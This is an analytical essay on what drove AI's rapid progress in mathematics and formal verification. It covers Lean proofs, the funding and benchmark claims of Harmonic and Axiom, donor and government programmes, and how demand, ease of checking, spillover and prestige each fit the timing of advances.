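The first two lines are the program, which subtracts the amount from the balance. The theorem contains the specification. Its precondition, named `enough`, is that the customer isn't withdrawing more than the account holds. Its postcondition is that the new balance plus the cash handed over equals the old balance. The last two lines are the proof. They replace `withdraw` with its definition and call `omega`, a Lean tactic that can prove simple statements about whole numbers.

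A programmer could test the program by withdrawing $30 from $100, but the proof covers every possible balance and amount. The precondition is necessary because Lean rounds negative results up to zero for natural numbers. Without it, a customer who withdrew $5 from an account holding $3 would leave a balance of $0 and receive $2 of the bank's money. The theorem would then be false, and Lean would reject any proof of it.

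The proof covers only what the specification includes. This program would satisfy its specification even if it let a stranger make the withdrawal. Two simultaneous withdrawals could also cause errors, because each might read the full balance before the other had changed it. Someone has to think of these problems and write further conditions to rule them out.

### Does skill at proofs carry over to code?

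Investors in Axiom are betting partly that its model's training in logic will transfer to software verification. In Menlo Ventures' *AI Will Write All the Code. Mathematics Will Prove It Works* (2026), which announced the March 2026 investment, Matt Kraning and C.C. Gong wrote that the model showed "early but striking signs" of this transfer, although it had been trained only on logic, not code.

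The evidence comes from VERINA, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, and Meta with 189 small programming tasks in Lean. Hong told Latent Space that Axiom's system had succeeded on 187 of them, or 99%, though the company had not officially published the result. OpenAI's o3 had scored 4.9%. *AGI Needs Formal Reasoning. Carina Hong is Building it at Axiom*, published by Madrona, another Axiom investor, gives 11 to 12% for the leading alternatives.

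Harmonic had already reported 96.8% in December 2025. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* explains that Aristotle proved 160 of the 189 programs correct and showed that 23 others did not meet their specifications, and the 96.8% counts both. If Harmonic is right about those 23, no system could have proved 187 of the same statements, so Axiom must have counted disproofs as successes too, or used a corrected set or a different version of the task. The two percentages therefore don't show which company's system performed better.

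The VERINA results are also weak evidence of transfer to commercial software. The benchmark's programs perform tasks such as sorting a list or compressing a string of repeated letters, and the proofs are in Lean, the language used in all of the Axiom model's practice. Proving a fact about such a program is a lot like proving a theorem in discrete mathematics. Menlo Ventures' claim that the model had never trained on code is also hard to take literally, since Lean is a programming language. And o3 is a general model from early 2025 that OpenAI did not build for Lean, so the gap between its 4.9% and the Axiom model's 99% shows that specialised training helps, but not that the training had to be mathematical. A better test would train two copies of one model for the same time, one on mathematical proofs and the other on verified programs, and compare the results.

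One of Aristotle's disproofs shows that more skill at proving won't settle whether a program or its specification is wrong. The program was meant to return the most frequent numbers in a list, but it violated its specification when two numbers appeared equally often. Harmonic first described this as a bug in the program and later, in the same post, as a mistake in the specification. Aristotle had proved only that the two disagreed, and a person had to decide which one to change.

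### Is there a market for verified software?

Formal verification already has a few customers. Menlo Ventures estimated the traditional market at low single-digit billions of dollars and said it had been limited to critical systems at organisations such as NASA and Amazon's cloud business. Cost was the main obstacle, because verification required people with doctorates and about 20 lines of proof for every line of code. Kraning and Gong expect that once verification is fast and automatic, there will be demand for it on almost any AI-written code whose errors would matter. They wrote that they were not investing for the traditional market.

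AI is making long formal proofs cheaper. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that in November 2026 Axiom translated the Stacks Project, a roughly 7,650-page reference work on algebraic geometry, into 16 million lines of Lean. At 20 lines of proof per line of code, a program of 800,000 lines would need the same amount of proof. This comparison covers only length, because the Stacks Project already states precisely what has to be proved, while most software has no such specification.

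Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, raised this objection in The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026). He said it isn't always possible to specify what it means for code to be correct. The article gives the example of social media services, which have to cope with the behaviour of millions of users. Hong partly agrees, and told Latent Space that people are "bad at specifying everything we want".

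An experiment by Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much a missing specification hinders a model's search for bugs. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old source code containing 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the program was supposed to follow. When the model tried to prove in ordinary language that the code obeyed the rule, it found all 21 bugs if the researchers supplied the rule, but only eight if it had to work out the rule from the code. When it reviewed the code without attempting a proof, it found 20 bugs with the rule and 11 without it.

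Better models may reduce the problem, since the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15 bugs by reviewing code without being given the rules. Some of these finds could come from memory, because Anthropic's recent models recognised most of the bugs disclosed before 2025 when asked about them. Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised.

The experiment raises another problem for the start-ups, because Mythos is a general model and found these bugs without Lean. Finding bugs does not prove that none are left, but it may be enough for many companies. A large laboratory can also offer bug-finding at little added cost, because programming customers have already paid for the model. It may therefore be able to undercut companies that sell only verification.

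Chip design looks like a better market. A company can't patch a circuit in a customer's computer the way it can patch software. Intel set aside $475 million in 1994 to replace Pentium processors that sometimes divided incorrectly. The specification is also often clear. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers should give the right sum for every pair, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs, too many to test. Chip companies already spend heavily on checking their designs. *Conclusions and Bigger Picture*, a set of slides from Stanford, says that checking takes more than half the effort in hardware projects, and that in over 85% of projects critical bugs still reach the first manufactured chips.

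On 27 October 2026 Harmonic announced that Aristotle could verify chip designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and software written in C, which is common in operating systems and industrial equipment. DIII-D, an American fusion laboratory, said Aristotle had rebuilt part of its reactor-control software in four hours from a research paper and a 254-word request. This is an early sign of use outside mathematics, but CNA, which reported the work, did not say whether the laboratory had paid for it.

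### Donors and governments

Donors gave much less money, and most of it went to work that anyone can use. In November 2023 XTX Markets, a London trading firm, created the $10 million AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize. Half is for the first openly shared model to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the rest is for progress toward that goal. The gold-scoring systems of 2025 were not eligible for the main prize because OpenAI and Google had not shared them openly.

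The progress contests used problems graded only on the final answer, and entries had to run within hours on limited hardware. Numina, a non-profit, won the first in July 2024 with 29 of 50 answers correct. An NVIDIA team won the second in April 2025 with 34 of 50 on harder problems.

XTX Markets also paid for the AI for Math Fund, which the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy launched in December 2024 with $9.2 million. By September 2025 the fund had awarded about $18 million in grants to 29 projects. It supports software, datasets and other tools that mathematicians need but that often get little support from companies or ordinary research grants.

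The US military's research agency, DARPA, launched a programme called Exponentiating Mathematics, or expMath, in the spring of 2025. It is meant to speed up pure mathematics with an AI "co-author" that can break a large problem into smaller ones and translate between ordinary and formal proofs. DARPA did not give a total budget in its announcement. It justified the programme by the usefulness of mathematics to science and technology, not by a market for proofs.

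Without expMath, these sums come to about $28 million, or 5% of what Harmonic and Axiom raised. Their effect could still be large, because free tools lower everyone's costs. Microsoft Research began developing the Lean proof checker in 2013, and charities now pay for much of the work on it. Volunteers wrote most of Mathlib, its library of basic theorems. Axiom could reach a perfect Putnam score within a year partly because it did not have to build these tools first.

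XTX Markets might benefit commercially too, since it uses machine learning to trade and recruits mathematicians. But it required winners to share their work, which suggests that its main aim was not to gain an advantage over other trading firms.

### Did expected demand drive the work of 2024 and 2025?

Expected demand explains the investment in Harmonic and Axiom reasonably well. Both companies told investors that they would sell to industry, and Harmonic named software engineering as a market two years before it could verify programs in C. But the intended customers changed between funding rounds, especially at Axiom, and neither company said in its public announcements how much customers would spend or by when. The investors seem to have bet first on a rare technical ability and only then on who would pay for it. They still expected demand, but so vaguely that a few years without sales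 could hardly prove them wrong.

Expected demand is a much weaker explanation for the large laboratories. OpenAI and Google certainly expected to sell better general models, but that would have been a reason to train on any subject that improved reasoning. Explaining the choice of mathematics would require signs that they expected customers for proofs, verified software or something similar. OpenAI's Olympiad researchers talked about general reasoning and deliberately avoided Lean, which a verification business would need. AlphaProof did use Lean, but Google DeepMind presented it as research and announced no plan to sell verification.

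There may have been a private forecast of commercial returns, and because the added cost was so low, even a modest forecast would have justified the spending. But curiosity, prestige or a small improvement in other products could also have justified it.

The start-ups can't explain much of the laboratories' progress either. Harmonic and Axiom raised about $559 million in these rounds, but only $75 million came before July 2025, when OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal scores.

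## Which explanation fits the order and timing of the advances?

The timing of the start-ups' funding rules it out as the main cause of the 2025 medals, and dates can help test the other explanations too. The explanations make predictions about when the work should have begun, which kinds of mathematics should have improved first, how well a laboratory that put its customers first should have done, and how mathematics should compare with other skills. Some of these predictions concern why laboratories worked on mathematics and others concern why the work succeeded, so an explanation that passes one test may make no prediction for another.

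### Why the work began

If current sales drove the work, it should have begun once customers were paying for mathematics. If laboratories were counting on later sales, their early papers might name a future product or buyer. If they believed that progress in mathematics would spill over into other areas, the papers would express a hope of improving reasoning in general. If they chose mathematics because it is easy to check, the papers would mention how easily a program can mark the results. Prestige and publicity are harder to test this way, because researchers seldom admit to such motives in a paper.

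Two OpenAI papers give the reasons for early work on mathematics. Both came out before ChatGPT, when the company had just begun to sell access to its models.

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) described GPT-f, a language model that wrote formal proofs. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, so his reasons for working on theorem proving probably influenced the company's plans. He and Stanislas Polu wrote that proving theorems very likely requires general and flexible reasoning, so an advance there would also be an advance in reasoning more broadly. They also liked that proof checkers are fast, which suits methods that search through many attempts, and that new training problems can be generated automatically. They compared theorem proving to Go, where a program can also tell who has won and can produce endless games by playing against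 itself.

GPT-f used Metamath, a proof system simpler than Lean. To prove that 3 + 2 = 5, it could use the rule that two things equal to a third are equal to each other, but it then had to supply the third. The expression 4 + 1 works because Metamath defines 5 as 4 + 1, which leaves only 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 to prove. A mechanical search struggles to find such an expression because the possibilities are endless, but a language model can suggest likely ones and use the checker to reject the bad ones. GPT-f proved 56% of the theorems that Polu and Sutskever had held back for testing, while the best earlier system had proved 21%.

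In the other paper, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the GSM8K school problems to diagnose what they called a "critical weakness" of language models, which did many things well but failed at problems with several steps. Making models larger looked hopeless on its own. Extrapolating from their results, the researchers estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, more than 50,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems. They instead trained a second model to choose the best of 100 solutions, reasoning that checking a solution is generally simpler than generating one. They used the stored answers to label the correct solutions in training. This improved results about as much as they would have expected from a model 30 times the size.

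Neither paper's introduction mentions a customer or a product. OpenAI's managers may still have had commercial hopes, since a company would not explain those in a research paper. In 2026, Sébastien Bubeck argued that mathematics teaches general reasoning. OpenAI's researchers had made the same argument in the 2020 paper, before anyone knew whether the work would succeed, so it was not invented afterwards to justify a success.

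These reasons also don't fully explain the timing. OpenAI's researchers wanted better reasoning in 2020, and programs could already check answers and proofs, yet Olympiad medals came four or five years later. The delay was probably because general models were not yet good enough to learn from such checks.

### Which kinds of mathematics came first

If ease of checking determines the order, AI should master final-answer problems and formal proofs before written proofs. If difficulty for people determines it, the form of the answer shouldn't matter, and AI should move from school exercises to contests and then to research. If the amount of training data determines it, formal proofs should come after written ones, because people have written fewer of them. If demand alone drives progress, it should slow once models are good enough for homework.

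| Kind of task | Who or what can check it | Difficulty for people | Human-written examples | First strong AI results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer problem | A program | School exercises to hard contests | Many | 2023 for school problems, 2024 to 2025 for contests |
| Formal proof of an Olympiad problem | A program | Hard contest, plus the work of formalizing it | Very few | July 2024 |
| Written proof of an Olympiad problem | An expert or a trained grader | Hard contest | Many | July 2025 |
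| Famous open problem | Depends on the form of the answer | Beyond any contest | None that solve it | May 2026 |

The Olympiad is the best place to compare the effects of checking and data, because its problems are about equally hard in formal and ordinary language. AlphaProof reached silver-medal level using Lean in July 2024, while general models still wrote very poor proofs in ordinary language in March 2025. Formal proofs are easier to check but there are fewer of them to train on, so this order favors ease of checking as the explanation. However, AlphaProof was a specialized system that spent days on a problem, and we don't know how well a similar effort on written proofs would have done in 2024. The lead was also short, since by July 2025 general models were solving as many Olympiad problems in ordinary language as the best formal system, and in less time.

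Ease of checking explains the timing less well among problems with a final answer. The same kind of program can mark answers to GSM8K and the AIME, yet more than two years passed between the first score above 90% on GSM8K and GPT-5's score above 90% on the AIME. How hard the problems are for people explains that gap much better.

It also explains why open problems came last, even though Lean can check proofs of those too. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes a benchmark of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Each problem is stated in Lean, and an AI system has to prove or disprove it within a fixed budget. These problems were harder than contest problems because their proofs were harder to find.

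Some results came in an order that would be very odd for a person. In 2020, GPT-f was proving theorems from Metamath, a library of formal mathematics. A year later, the much larger GPT-3 struggled with problems that Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle-school student could solve. Metamath could reject a bad step and let GPT-f try another, while a model writing an ordinary solution usually couldn't recover from its first mistake. In this case, how easily the work could be checked predicts the order better than how hard it is for people. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because GPT-f had trained on other theorems from the same library.

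The Jacobian conjecture is a stranger case because it was very hard to settle but the answer was easy to check. It concerns functions made of polynomials that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The conjecture says that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, other polynomials can always reverse the function. One function that has such a determinant but sends two different inputs to the same output is enough to refute it, and a computer can check both properties with ordinary algebra.

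The Jacobian conjecture had been open since 1939. Claude Fable's counterexample became public on a Sunday in July 2026, and others had verified it by the next morning, according to Roytburg's *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (2026). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz independently checked it in Isabelle, another proof checker, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Blumberg, quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, said it was "exactly the kind of thing" he would expect AI to be able to do, and that finding a counterexample is different from proving a theorem.

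The other results of 2026 don't strongly support the idea that AI reached open problems first where a single example was enough. *Counterexample Machines*, by Chavez Calva, describes OpenAI's disproof in May of Erdős' unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof showed that this number can grow faster than Erdős had thought. No single arrangement of points could prove this, because the claim is about ever larger values of n, so mathematicians had to judge a general argument. By September OpenAI was reporting progress in fields as different as group theory, coding theory and quantum complexity, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

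How hard problems are for people therefore predicts the broad order best, and ease of checking explains some of the exceptions. The amount of human-written data predicts it worst, partly because a system with a proof checker can generate more data itself. Difficulty predicts that AI will solve school problems before research problems, but not how quickly. Laboratories also influenced the order by choosing what to work on, and they usually moved to harder problems once their models had mastered easier ones.

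### A laboratory that followed its customers

Anthropic's choice to put less weight on competition problems is close to a natural experiment. If demand governs progress, its models should have led in programming and fallen behind in mathematics. If skill carries over strongly between the two, they should have kept up in both. Under derived demand, a company with many programming customers should have wanted more training on mathematics, since that would have improved its product.

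Anthropic wrote in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) that it had "optimized somewhat less for math and computer science competition problems" in favour of business tasks. So it was choosing practical work over contests in both subjects, rather than simply choosing programming over mathematics. It did this even though contest problems are easier to check.

Epoch AI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* compares the model with its predecessor and two rivals:

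| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice AIME exams | 8% | 58% | 73% | 53% |
| Hardest problems in MATH | 57% | 91% | 95% | 93% |
| Aider Polyglot (programming exercises) | 52% | 65% | 62% | 57% |
| Length of software task completed half the time | 21 minutes | 1 hour | 39 minutes | 27 minutes |

The last row measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best result on both programming tests but was behind o1 on both mathematics tests. Data Phoenix reported that it also trailed o3-mini, R1 and an early version of Grok 3 on the real 2024 AIME. It did much better at repairing bugs in real software. Anthropic reported 63.7% on SWE-bench Verified, while DeepSeek had reported 49.2% for R1. However, the companies used different set-ups, and Anthropic left out 11 problems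 that its systems could not run. Epoch AI's overall index gave Claude the same score as o1, so Claude wasn't weaker in general.

This fits a demand-driven explanation, but the improvement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not. In four months Claude gained 50 points on the practice AIME and 13 on the programming exercises, even though Anthropic had put less emphasis on contests. Points on the two tests aren't equivalent, and part of the gain came from letting the model reason at length before answering, which Anthropic said helped notably in mathematics and science. Still, although Anthropic lost the lead in mathematics by following its customers, its models kept improving in the subject.

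The pattern lasted through 2025. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, a method for finding a few underlying factors behind many scores. One factor, which looked like general capability, accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that scored high on the second factor tended to do well on tasks that involve operating a computer, and badly on vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers on this factor were all versions of Claude. The factor was only borderline significant, but it suggests that being the best at programming did not make a model exceptional at advanced mathematics.

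Anthropic's models then caught up within months. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in early 2026, and that the later Fable 5 scored 88%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at about 75%. Fable 5's score is on a revised set of problems, so the gain may not be exact.

Written proofs improved just as suddenly. Enterprise DNA reported that in MathArena's test on the March 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47% and GPT-5.4 scored 95%. In April, Anthropic reported 97.6% for its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to a summary by hugobowne (*Section 6*). Two of the three models that judged those proofs were Anthropic's, which may have raised the score, but bias is unlikely to explain a 50-point gain over Opus 4.6.

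Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found a more gradual change across many tests. Most Claude models did worse in mathematics than expected from their overall level, but the difference had shrunk to less than a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Anthropic hasn't explained how it caught up. It may have trained its models more on mathematics, or they may have become capable enough in general to need little extra training. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased model improved a result about the Riemann zeta function that August. The employee who set the task was not a mathematician, and he mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Anthropic also employed at least two mathematicians, who checked the result. A general model did the work with little mathematical guidance, but this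 doesn't show what it had trained on.

Customers probably didn't cause the sudden improvement. No published figures show a jump in customer payments for AI mathematics early in 2026. The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged help from AI did rise from 4% in April to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI, but Mythos Preview was already writing nearly perfect Olympiad proofs by April. Researchers seem to have adopted the tools because they had become good.

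Commercial demand can explain Anthropic's priorities in 2025, and so part of the difference between its models and its rivals'. But it can't explain why models from every leading laboratory improved so quickly at mathematics, including those from Anthropic, which had said it was concentrating on something else.

Anthropic's case also fits poorly with derived demand. If competition mathematics were among the best ways to improve a programming assistant, Anthropic had as much reason as anyone to train on it heavily. Instead it reduced its emphasis on competition mathematics and led in programming. This is consistent with the transfer experiments, in which mathematical training raised programming scores, because training directly on real software may have raised them more.

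GPT-6 Astra showed the opposite imbalance in September 2026. It scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, but its 164 on the software engineering index was behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. OpenAI called Astra the best model for software engineering to date, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it led on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Astra's rank in programming therefore depends on the test, but its record in mathematics did not come with a clear lead in programming.

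None of this rules out a good deal of spillover. Epoch AI found that models' rankings on tests of different subjects had a median correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.79 for tests of the same subject, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One general ability could produce these correlations, but so could laboratories working on every subject at once.

### Programming and board games

If fast progress required commercial demand, AI should have improved quickly at programming and slowly at board games. If easy checks were enough once a system could learn from them, AI should have improved quickly at both, as it did at mathematics.

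Progress in programming doesn't show which explanation is right, because programming is in strong demand and its results are also easy to check. In May 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, why AI had improved so much more at software engineering than at everything else. Douglas answered that it was partly because software engineering is "very verifiable". Later he considered whether laboratories had concentrated on programming because it was the most valuable skill. He didn't think so, but said he might reconsider if programming moved far ahead of other computer work.

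Board games are more informative. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and its successor AlphaZero surpassed the strongest existing programs at Go, chess and shogi the next year. Few people wanted to buy a superhuman Go program, but a win was easy to check and brought the company worldwide fame. So AI can advance very quickly without customers for the skill itself.

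Go was an easier subject for reinforcement learning than mathematics, though. One player always wins, so a system can learn from every game, unlike a mathematics problem that it never solves. AlphaGo's skill also did not transfer to other tasks, although AlphaProof later used methods descended from AlphaZero.

Three skills can't show how much each cause contributed. Suppose we give each skill 10 points for progress and mark whether each possible cause was present (1) or absent (0):

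| Skill | Cheap checks | Strong demand | High prestige | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Programming | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Board games | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The table fits two explanations equally well. Easy checks might contribute all 10 points and the other causes nothing, or easy checks might contribute nothing while demand and prestige contribute 10 points each. The table also simplifies real cases, since programming has some prestige too, and it leaves out the quality of general models.

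It would help to compare mathematics with a skill that is in strong demand but hard to check, such as writing persuasive essays or giving legal advice. If AI improved at these as fast as at mathematics, ease of checking would matter less than it seems to. But a skill that is hard to check is also hard to measure. Apparently slow progress in essay writing could mean that models are learning slowly, or only that readers disagree about which essays are better.

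### The explanations against the four tests

In this table, "fits" means only that the record is consistent with the explanation, since several explanations can fit the same fact. "Silent" means that the explanation makes no clear prediction or the evidence can't test it. Expected demand is marked "silent" throughout because no laboratory published a sales forecast that could turn out wrong.

| Explanation | Early reasons | Order within mathematics | Anthropic's choice | Programming and board games |
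|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely demand-driven | **Does not fit:** work began before there were customers for it | **Does not fit:** progress continued far beyond homework | **Does not fit:** it predicts the lag in 2025 but not the large gains or the catch-up | **Does not fit:** Go had almost no buyers |
| Derived demand | **Silent:** the papers named no product that mathematics would improve | **Silent:** it doesn't say which kind of mathematics helps products most | **Does not fit:** Anthropic led in programming with less emphasis on contests | **Does not fit:** skill at Go improved no major product |
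| Expected demand | **Silent:** the papers gave no sales forecast | **Silent:** nobody forecast sales for each kind of mathematics | **Silent:** Anthropic published no forecast for mathematics | **Silent:** hopes of later AI products could lie behind either skill |
| Cheap checking | **Fits:** both papers used it, and GPT-f's named it as a reason | **Fits:** formal proofs came before written ones, though difficulty explains more of the order | **Silent:** checks were equally cheap for Anthropic and its rivals | **Fits:** both skills had cheap checks and improved quickly |
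| Spillover | **Fits:** Polu and Sutskever hoped to improve reasoning in general | **Silent:** it doesn't predict an order | **Does not fit:** the lead in one skill did not bring the lead in the other | **Does not fit:** skill at Go did not spread, though the methods did |
| Prestige and publicity | **Silent:** papers seldom state such motives | **Silent:** harder problems are usually more famous too | **Silent:** Anthropic has not said why it caught up | **Fits:** success at Go brought fame without sales |
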